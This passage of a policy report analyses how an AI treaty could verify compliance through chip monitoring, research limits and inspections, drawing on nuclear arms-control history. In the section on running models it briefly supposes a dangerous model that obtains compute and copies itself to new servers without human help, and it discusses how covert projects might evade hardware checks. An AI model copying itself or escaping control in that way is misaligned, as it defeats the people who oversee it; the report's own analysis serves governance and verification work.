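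Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various compute limits. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, twice Barnett's hardware cap. The draft would have to rely on legal prohibitions and monitoring people to stop research on that scale.

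These estimates could be too low or too high. Published papers usually leave out failed experiments, so the researchers probably used more compute than Barnett could count. They may also have used more compute than they needed, because chips were fairly plentiful and they had little reason to economize. The study covers only two families of open models and leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

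Research is also coming to require more computation. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold each year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, by the power figures given earlier, and would still be much smaller than the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide.

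A public contest gives a more recent example of what people can do with eight H100s. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One contribution, an optimizer called Muon, later helped train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. (An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.)

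Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, a 3-fold gain to adapted ideas and only a 1.6-fold gain to new inventions. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million weights probably differs a great deal from training one with over 100 billion. Muon shows that experiments on eight chips can produce a useful idea, but this one example doesn't show how many other such ideas failed on larger models.

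Company spending suggests that frontier research normally takes far more compute than the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research.

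For MiniMax, the remainder is about $109 million over a year. That would rent roughly 4,000 to 8,000 chips around the clock at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. A covert project with the same needs would face a real risk of detection through hardware checks. But companies may use more compute than they need, and a project that copied known methods could skip many experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of research spending that goes to experiments among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help resolve.

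### Gains that appear only at scale

Barnett measured the compute behind an idea's first publication. Researchers may need much more to find out whether the idea works in a frontier model, and the benefit may itself depend on the size of the model. To compare methods, researchers use

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

where both methods reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

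Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first replaced components of a small transformer with older ones to measure how much each improvement contributed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

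They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute levels, they estimated a 352-fold gain. They calculated that a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of this total, measured logarithmically so that every doubling counts equally.

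If Gundlach and colleagues are right, someone with few chips benefits much less from better algorithms than a frontier company does. They estimate that algorithmic progress for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations may have been only about 20-fold over the period, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. That is much slower than the threefold rate in the MIRI draft, although a violator with even one H100 could manage far more than 10¹⁶ operations. They also point out that an important method may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a limit on compute could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

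The evidence for the exact numbers is weak. The largest transformers in the scaling experiments had about 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 extrapolates far beyond the models tested. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the assumed difference in scaling was varied by 25 percent. However, the study ends in 2023, so it leaves out newer methods, including reasoning models.

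Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate "compute-independent" advances, which help at any scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale. They estimate from published results gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. They classify both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed had gains below 2.

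They also tested several methods on two small language models, training each for 50,000 steps. A result below 1 means the method needed more compute than the unmodified model.

| Method | Type | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
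| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted, but neither beat the unmodified model at either size. The claim that such methods help in large models therefore still rests on results from other studies. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the model grew, with the combined gain falling from 3.48 to 1.80. It's hard to know from only two small models whether that decline would continue. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions might slow progress but could not prevent all of it.

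These findings are compatible with Barnett's, because a method can take little compute to discover and still need a large cluster to be worth much. The transformer, the clearest example, came from experiments that eight modern chips could repeat in an afternoon, but its estimated advantage grew to a factor of hundreds only at frontier scale. A small hidden laboratory could make a discovery like that, but might not be able to distinguish it from ideas that work in small experiments and fail in large ones. Scher cites industry practitioners who say such failures are common.

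Past discoveries are also an imperfect guide to research under a treaty. Barnett thinks strict caps might push researchers toward methods that take less compute both to develop and to use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that having fewer chips already pushes companies to try risky ideas that could save a great deal of compute, though it also puts them at a disadvantage when they need to test whether an idea works at scale. A covert project would face the same pressure, so the growing compute requirements in Barnett's data may overstate what it would need.

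### How the two kinds of check depend on each other

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would be well suited to AI research but poorly suited to training a frontier model. At the rate assumed earlier, it could perform 10²¹ operations, enough for about half of Barnett's innovations, in 42 minutes. Training one of the most powerful models of 2024 would take about 290 days. If its researchers found a method ten times as efficient at that scale, the same run would take 29 days.

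Inspectors who fail to stop hidden research therefore have to find more of the hidden hardware. If they find nearly all the large clusters, a covert team may have good ideas but be unable to test them properly or build much with them.

Hidden research is easier to detect when it needs more chips. Scher regards clusters of around eight H100s as "effectively undetectable", so inspectors would have to learn about research that small from the people involved. A project that needed thousands of chips to test its ideas would also risk discovery through its chips.

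## Could the inspectors' advantage wear away?

Inspectors keep their advantage as long as dangerous AI requires more chips than anyone can hide. They could lose it if more chips ended up where they couldn't inspect them, or if developers needed fewer chips.

*The Closing Window* examines what would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Its author, Peter Barnett of MIRI, also measured the compute behind 36 research innovations. The paper assumes an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty, lists 15 developments that would weaken such an agreement, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

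| Rating | Hardware | Training thresholds | Dangerous models | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | | | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement lack credibility |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Distributed training improves; limits on research fail | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states |
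| Almost impossible to reverse | | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach to AI appears | Someone develops a dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can run itself | |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the paper gives no probabilities or dates for them. They do follow a pattern, in that a government can still find and seize a chip it lost track of but can't recall a method or model that people have copied.

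Even so, Barnett thinks a very wide spread of chips might be irreversible in practice. Smuggling is one cause. Governments might also stockpile chips before an expected ban, refuse to open military data centers, or stay out of the agreement. Most of the world's AI computing power currently sits in relatively few large data centers, which helps inspectors. But the absolute number of chips elsewhere is growing, and a violator needs only enough for one large training run.

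A failure of the monitoring equipment would be easier to repair. States could demand full access to each other's workloads, or have the chips switched off, until they trusted the equipment again. They might have to do this even if nobody had cheated, because a strong suspicion that someone could defeat the equipment would also undermine the agreement.

### How quickly better methods reduce the chips needed

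A compute threshold works only if training an advanced model requires a large, monitored cluster and any model that someone can train below the threshold is safe. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions less likely to hold over time.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that the length of the run and the capability of the model stay fixed. If better methods divide the necessary compute by g each year, then after t years

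chips needed = 100,000 ÷ gᵗ

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table shows how long the same run would take to shrink to various sizes.

| Chips needed | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (a site that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide) | 2.7 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 (the most that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unmonitored) | 8.0 years | 2.1 years |
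| 1 | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

By the power figures given earlier, 100,000 H100s draw about 128 megawatts before cooling and networking, and few sites can supply that much. A run on 1,000 chips would need a hundredth of that. Barnett expects control through compute would become infeasible at some point if progress continued, for example once a single consumer GPU was enough for a run.

The lower rows of the table are the least reliable, because they assume a method works as well on a few chips as on many. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains appear only at large scale and estimated progress of just 1.3-fold a year for very small training runs. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take almost 18 years.

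Barnett does not explain why the published estimates differ by a factor of 20, but differences in method probably account for much of the gap. Narrow estimates measure how much less compute a model needs to predict text equally well. Broader ones measure how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older model's test scores. These also count gains from better training data, later stages of training, and learning from the outputs of stronger models, so they tend to be higher.

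Estimates also depend on the period they cover. The 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain averages about 2.5-fold a year, near the bottom of the range. An estimate covering the last year or two could be much higher if progress has sped up, but it would rest on fewer models, and many companies don't disclose their compute use. Researchers have measured progress at different scales, which can also make estimates differ.

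The broad measure is usually more relevant to an inspector, because a covert project could use better data and learn from other developers' models as well as adopt better algorithms. Learning from other developers' models would help less under an agreement that had stopped everyone from training stronger ones.

### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one data center or a few. Distributed training spreads the work over more sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that splits 100,000 H100s across 20 data centers, with 5,000 in each. They report substantial progress in small experiments and evidence that the approach would also work at large scale, but they think it is unclear how successful it would be. According to Barnett, both frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing research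 on distributed training.

Distributed training doesn't reduce the total number of chips, so inspectors with a full count of production would still find 100,000 missing. Inspectors who rely on finding buildings would have to look for smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that even modest advances could force inspectors to monitor small clusters very invasively.

*The Closing Window* suggests several responses. An agreement could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have or lower the number of chips it may contain. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although Barnett thinks a competent adversary might defeat this check. Intelligence agencies could also search for such projects directly.

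Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse. After a twentyfold gain in efficiency, the run in Scher and Thiergart's example would need only 5,000 chips. One of the 20 data centers could then do all of it, so the violator would not need distributed training.

An entirely new approach to AI could have the same effect much faster, though Barnett calls this possibility more speculative. Today's "reasoning" models already use inference scaling, in which a finished model produces better answers by running for longer. If running a permitted model for longer could make it dangerous, a rule about training would not cover that, and inspectors would have to monitor inference too. But the longer runs may take so much compute that only large clusters can do them, in which case inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters.

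### Why running a model is harder to stop than training it

According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Only a few are needed to run it afterward. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, the most MIRI's draft allows without monitoring, could hold such a model.

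This is why Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of what the paper calls "catastrophically dangerous" models instead of trying to contain them later. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that can substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Once a dangerous model exists, ordering its deletion does not solve the problem. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. The developer may also have kept another copy, which would be much easier for it than for an outside thief. Even an honest developer could not prove that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore thinks that creating such a model should at least trigger monitoring of everything the developer runs, but warns that this might come too late if a copy is already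 elsewhere.

Inspectors would then need to find clusters of a few chips as well as clusters of thousands, and check that none of them was running the model or using it for prohibited work. The evidence on finding hidden hardware is weakest for the small clusters.

Publishing the weights would make control harder still. If the developer had shared them with only a few people, authorities might prevent further spread, but they could hardly verify that they had succeeded. Barnett thinks that after thousands of downloads, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model. The worst case in the paper is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without human help. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet, and notes that even these might fail.

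The gap between training and running a model also affects how much a violator can do with hidden chips. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is poorly suited to training a frontier model. But if its owner obtained the weights of a finished model, and each copy needed 16 chips, the cluster could run about 60 copies at once, and those copies could do AI research.

### Research without a research team

Many proposed checks on hidden research depend on watching or questioning people. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers secretly, because there are so few of them. But if AI systems did the research, restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective.

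In the earlier whistleblowing illustration, a team of 200 had an 87 percent chance of being exposed each year, while a team of ten had only about a 10 percent chance. AI could let the smaller team do the larger one's work.

The project would still need chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that current trends point to AI that can develop its own successor "given enough compute". A hidden project would have to divide its chips between running the AI researchers and testing their ideas. If it had 1,000 chips and used them to run 60 copies of a model, it would have almost none left for experiments.

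People disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow automated research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. A compute bottleneck would appear at the second step, because extra researchers achieve little if they are all waiting for chips to run experiments.

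Davidson thinks recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this bottleneck. Research labor grew faster there, compute did not, and progress still roughly doubled in speed. But a bottleneck could appear later, as labor becomes more plentiful relative to chips. Some new methods might also emerge only when developers train at a larger scale than before. Davidson calls compute bottlenecks "still plausible".

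This evidence is less alarming when applied to a hidden project. Anthropic has an enormous amount of compute, so its experience shows that a well-equipped laboratory can use much more research labor before a shortage of chips holds it back. A project with 1,000 chips would probably reach that point much sooner.

Automated research would make an agreement rely more on hardware checks, because a hidden project would have many fewer researchers who might expose it and would need more chips to replace them.

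### How much AI research is automated now?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the most direct figure, estimating that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and humans supervised the work. The company also published measurements of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. The compute measurement is an early, voluntary version of the disclosures that Lifland wants.

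METR looked at the effect on progress instead. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

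*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, the pace without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace, instead of twice.

METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on how it analyzes the benchmarks. Different choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

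Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can see its conclusion that no bottleneck was in sight but not all of the reasoning behind it. The full analysis would be especially useful for judging how far hidden chips could take an automated project.

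AI is improving faster at some parts of research than at others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks models can complete, mainly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A covert project today would probably need a few experienced people to decide what to work on, and inspectors could try to find those people.

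This evidence also raises a question about Barnett's plan, which would let people keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous models includes those that substantially help to develop dangerous ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If later models meet Barnett's definition, an agreement would need to include inference monitoring from its first day.

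### How governments could slow the erosion

An agreement could lower its thresholds as methods improve. At the threefold rate, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² after 4.2 years to rule out the same capabilities. But 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about 18 days, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. A hundredfold cut would lower it from 16 chips to less than a fifth of one. An agreement can therefore keep lowering its thresholds for a few years at the low estimate, and perhaps only one at the high estimate, before the rules apply to ordinary computers.

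Limits on research would slow the progress that wears away the inspectors' advantage. Suppose a ban cut research effort to 10 percent of its earlier level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress, measured in doublings per year, fell in proportion. A hundredfold gain would then take about 42 years at the low estimate and 11 years at the high one. Progress might not fall that far, since a small group can concentrate on the most promising ideas, and automated research could replace some of the lost effort.

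Governments could also control new chip production. *The Closing Window* predicts that this will remain considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, partly because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the industry concentrated. The paper also suggests limiting sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead.

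If every new chip went to a monitored site, hidden projects would have to rely on a shrinking stock. Better methods could still outweigh the loss:

yearly change in hidden capacity = share of chips still working × g

If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year and methods improved threefold, hidden capacity would grow by a factor of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, each year. If research limits had cut progress to a tenth of that rate, as in the illustration above, g would be about 1.12 and hidden capacity would shrink by about 11 percent a year. Under the sixtyfold estimate, the same limits would leave g at about 1.5, and hidden capacity would still grow by about 20 percent a year. Controlling chip production therefore helps inspectors much more when research is also limited, but even both measures together could fail if the high estimate is right.

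Barnett advises governments to act early, because these measures are most useful before dangerous models exist and Barnett sees no reliable way to tell when time is running out. Some preparation could begin without a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

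Another reply is that better methods also help the owners of large clusters, which Scher and Thiergart call the "performance effect". If a monitored developer has 100,000 chips and a covert project has 1,000, a method that both can use leaves the developer's hundredfold lead in compute unchanged. The lead could grow in practice if the best methods work better at large scale.

The argument assumes that the improvements are widely available. A covert project that kept a tenfold improvement to itself would cut the developer's lead from hundredfold to tenfold. As in the AI Futures Project's similar argument about covert projects, the lead would also shrink under a complete halt, and it offers little protection if any model above a fixed level of capability is dangerous, for example because it can help someone make a biological weapon.

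## What happened when past treaties counted hardware or banned research?

Governments have checked compliance with nuclear agreements for more than 50 years. Baker reviewed this record and found no known major failure by the strongest systems in wide use, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. These systems track physical things: uranium and plutonium, missiles, and the shock waves and particles from test explosions. Governments have done worse at detecting secret research and judging each other's intentions. They usually had much less access when they tried, though, so a fair comparison has to account for access as well as what they were looking for.

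### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared what it had and where, and the other side's inspectors checked. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, American teams carried out 114 inspections in 60 days in the summer of 1988, covering 129 Soviet sites. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other restricted items.

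The work was mostly simple measurement. Each side measured examples of the other's missiles and launchers, and its inspectors used the dimensions and weights to recognize restricted items on later visits. Inspectors named a site only after entering the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. Inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country and monitored what left it.

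By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, the numbers each was required to destroy according to the Federation of American Scientists history. American inspectors observed every Soviet elimination.

Warheads are harder to count than missiles, because they sit inside a missile's nose and their design is secret. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) avoided much of this difficulty by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. For each type,

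counted warheads = number deployed × warheads assigned to each

Under START, fifty missiles assigned ten warheads each counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried fewer. Inspectors could then count missiles and spot-check that none carried more than its assigned number. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* gives the limits as 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. An AI agreement could use a similar rule by treating every declared chip as if it ran at its peak rate.

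START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* reports that the two sides finished their reductions on time in December 2001 and kept to the limits until the treaty expired eight years later. The US State Department found that Russia complied with the central limits for the treaty's full 15-year term, according to Collina and Crail's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010).

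Some disputes were still open when the treaty expired. Russia complained, for instance, that the United States had not shown conclusively that B-1 bombers converted to conventional missions could never carry nuclear weapons again. Both sides could count the bombers, but they disagreed about how they might be used later.

### Missiles outside the count

Inspectors under the INF Treaty missed 72 SS-23 missiles. The Soviet Union had sent 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany two years before signing the treaty, and the United States did not learn of them until 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The Soviet Union said it had not violated the treaty, because the transfers came before it and the three countries had not signed it. The United States accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith.

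American inspectors had visited Soviet sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but the treaty let them enter only listed sites. The inspections went as planned, and the inspectors watched the destruction of all 239 SS-23s that the Soviet Union had declared. The 72 others, about 23 percent of the total of 311, were not in the count.

A poor independent estimate made the gap harder to notice. In his statement *The SS-23 Issue*, US congressman Hyde (1990) recalls that a 1988 Pentagon publication had put the Soviet inventory at "over 75". American officials therefore readily accepted a declaration of 200 missiles, to which Moscow later added 39. Chip inspectors would have the same trouble spotting an incomplete declaration if they did not know how many chips factories had made.

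The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that East Germany's new reformist government revealed the missiles in February 1990 and that American spy satellites spotted some of them afterwards.

Intelligence agencies did better with a later violation, Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials think Russia probably began developing the missile covertly by the mid-2000s. The United States had identified worrying activity by 2008, publicly declared a violation in 2014, and concluded that Russia had deployed the missile by about the end of 2016.

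Washington therefore had roughly eight years' warning before deployment, but the treaty still collapsed. Russia denied that the missile could fly farther than 500 kilometers, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to reporters and foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew. The United States withdrew that August. Inspectors could easily have counted the missiles, but the dispute was about their range, which inspectors could not see.

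### North Korea and South Africa

In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check two countries' declarations of material they had produced before inspectors arrived. It got opposite results, largely because only one government cooperated.

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said its plutonium came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990, in which workers had chemically separated it from used reactor fuel. Inspectors took samples to test this claim.

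Separated plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years and turns into americium-241, which reprocessing removes. After t years, the share of plutonium-241 that has decayed is

share decayed = 1 − 2^(−t/14)

About 5 percent of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 within one year and about 14 percent within three, so the amount of americium shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. Samples from North Korea pointed to several purification campaigns instead of one. The declared plutonium also did not match the declared waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had reported, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

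The analysis could not show how much plutonium was missing. Measuring more waste might have helped, and the United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared buildings that looked suitable for storing it. North Korea called the buildings military installations and refused access, according to a United Nations account. The IAEA concluded that it could not confirm the declaration as correct and complete, and in February 1993 it formally requested access to both sites. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested its first bomb.

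South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the same treaty in July 1991. Inspectors started checking its uranium that year, but President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly admit to the weapons program until March 1993. The government then let inspectors talk to former staff and visit the sites they asked to see. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, and found the result consistent with South Africa's declaration.

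Even so, the inspectors could conclude only that they had found no sign of missing material, because old production records always leave some uncertainty. In North Korea, physical evidence had exposed a false declaration within months, but inspectors needed the government's permission to find out more.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq before 1991

Iraq had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material while the country secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work went on at the complex inspectors were visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Time's *Bomb Brigades* later described the IAEA's failure to spot the program before the 1991 Gulf War as an embarrassment.

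After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far broader powers. They uncovered the main parts of the program within months, with help from a defector and seized documents. The country and the target were the same as before, and the main change was in the inspectors' access.

According to Baker, the old system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though every weapons program it missed was discovered or abandoned before producing a bomb. Iraq came close enough to a bomb that governments greatly strengthened the rules. Under the IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol, countries declare more of their activities, and inspectors can visit more places and collect environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Investigating a suspicious site also takes much less political effort than before.

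Countries have to agree to the protocol, however, and Syria had not. Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in September 2007, before it began operating. Inspectors had missed the reactor despite its size, and intelligence agencies found it.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of material they used to measure. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the campaign. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

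The agency has also been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said the material could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should normally check such material every month. They missed about 17 checks between June 2025 and November 2026.

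Access to the rest of Iran's program has varied. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities. In June 2026 the agency said an interim US-Iran deal required access, while Tehran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

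The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle prevents inspections and accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran replies that the United States might use what inspectors learn to choose targets. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Scher has suggested paying whistleblowers to expose hidden AI research, but the Iranian case shows that a rival's rewards can also give a government a reason, or an excuse, to keep inspectors out.

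A similar gap would be worse for chips, because returning inspectors can measure uranium again but cannot reconstruct 17 months of unrecorded computation.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the closest major precedent for a ban on research, although it bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons and does not mention research. It included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons program, which American officials later described as the world's largest.

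Other governments had suspicions. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States had found the Soviet Union in violation by 1984, according to Collina and Crail. But outsiders learned the scale of the program mainly from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that it had inherited an offensive program.

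American officials still could not say in 2010 whether the Soviet biological weapons program that Russia inherited had completely ended. The Biological Weapons Convention lets countries study dangerous organisms to develop defenses, so finding them in a laboratory does not prove a violation. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI research would have a similar problem with methods that serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.

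The Soviet case is weak evidence that research is harder to detect than hardware. The program employed tens of thousands of people and had large production plants, yet foreign governments misjudged the plants as well as the research. They had no right to inspect either.

Iraq after 1991 is a better comparison, because inspectors had strong powers to search for both nuclear and biological weapons. They exposed the main nuclear program in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological program until July 1995. It disclosed much more that August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The biological program was smaller, and its equipment had more civilian uses.

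Physical evidence still helped inspectors in Iraq. The country had imported tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and inspectors pressed the government to explain where the nutrients had gone. Hidden AI research might be exposed in the same way if it used enough chips.

### A false alarm about Iraq

In 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the agencies tended to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of more deception. For example, many analysts thought Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for artillery rockets.

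Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could visit sites across the country. In early March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American investigators then found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991, though Saddam Hussein had hoped to regain the ability to make such weapons once sanctions ended.

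The agencies may therefore have been partly right about Saddam's intentions, though they were wrong about Iraq's weapons. Inspectors on the ground got closer to the truth, but they could not prove in a few months that the weapons were absent to governments that already expected deception. A false alarm about a hidden AI project could be similarly dangerous if it led a rival to abandon an agreement or attack a data center.

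### Secret science outside treaties

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through Western journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found that leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, and inferred that their governments had made the work secret. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

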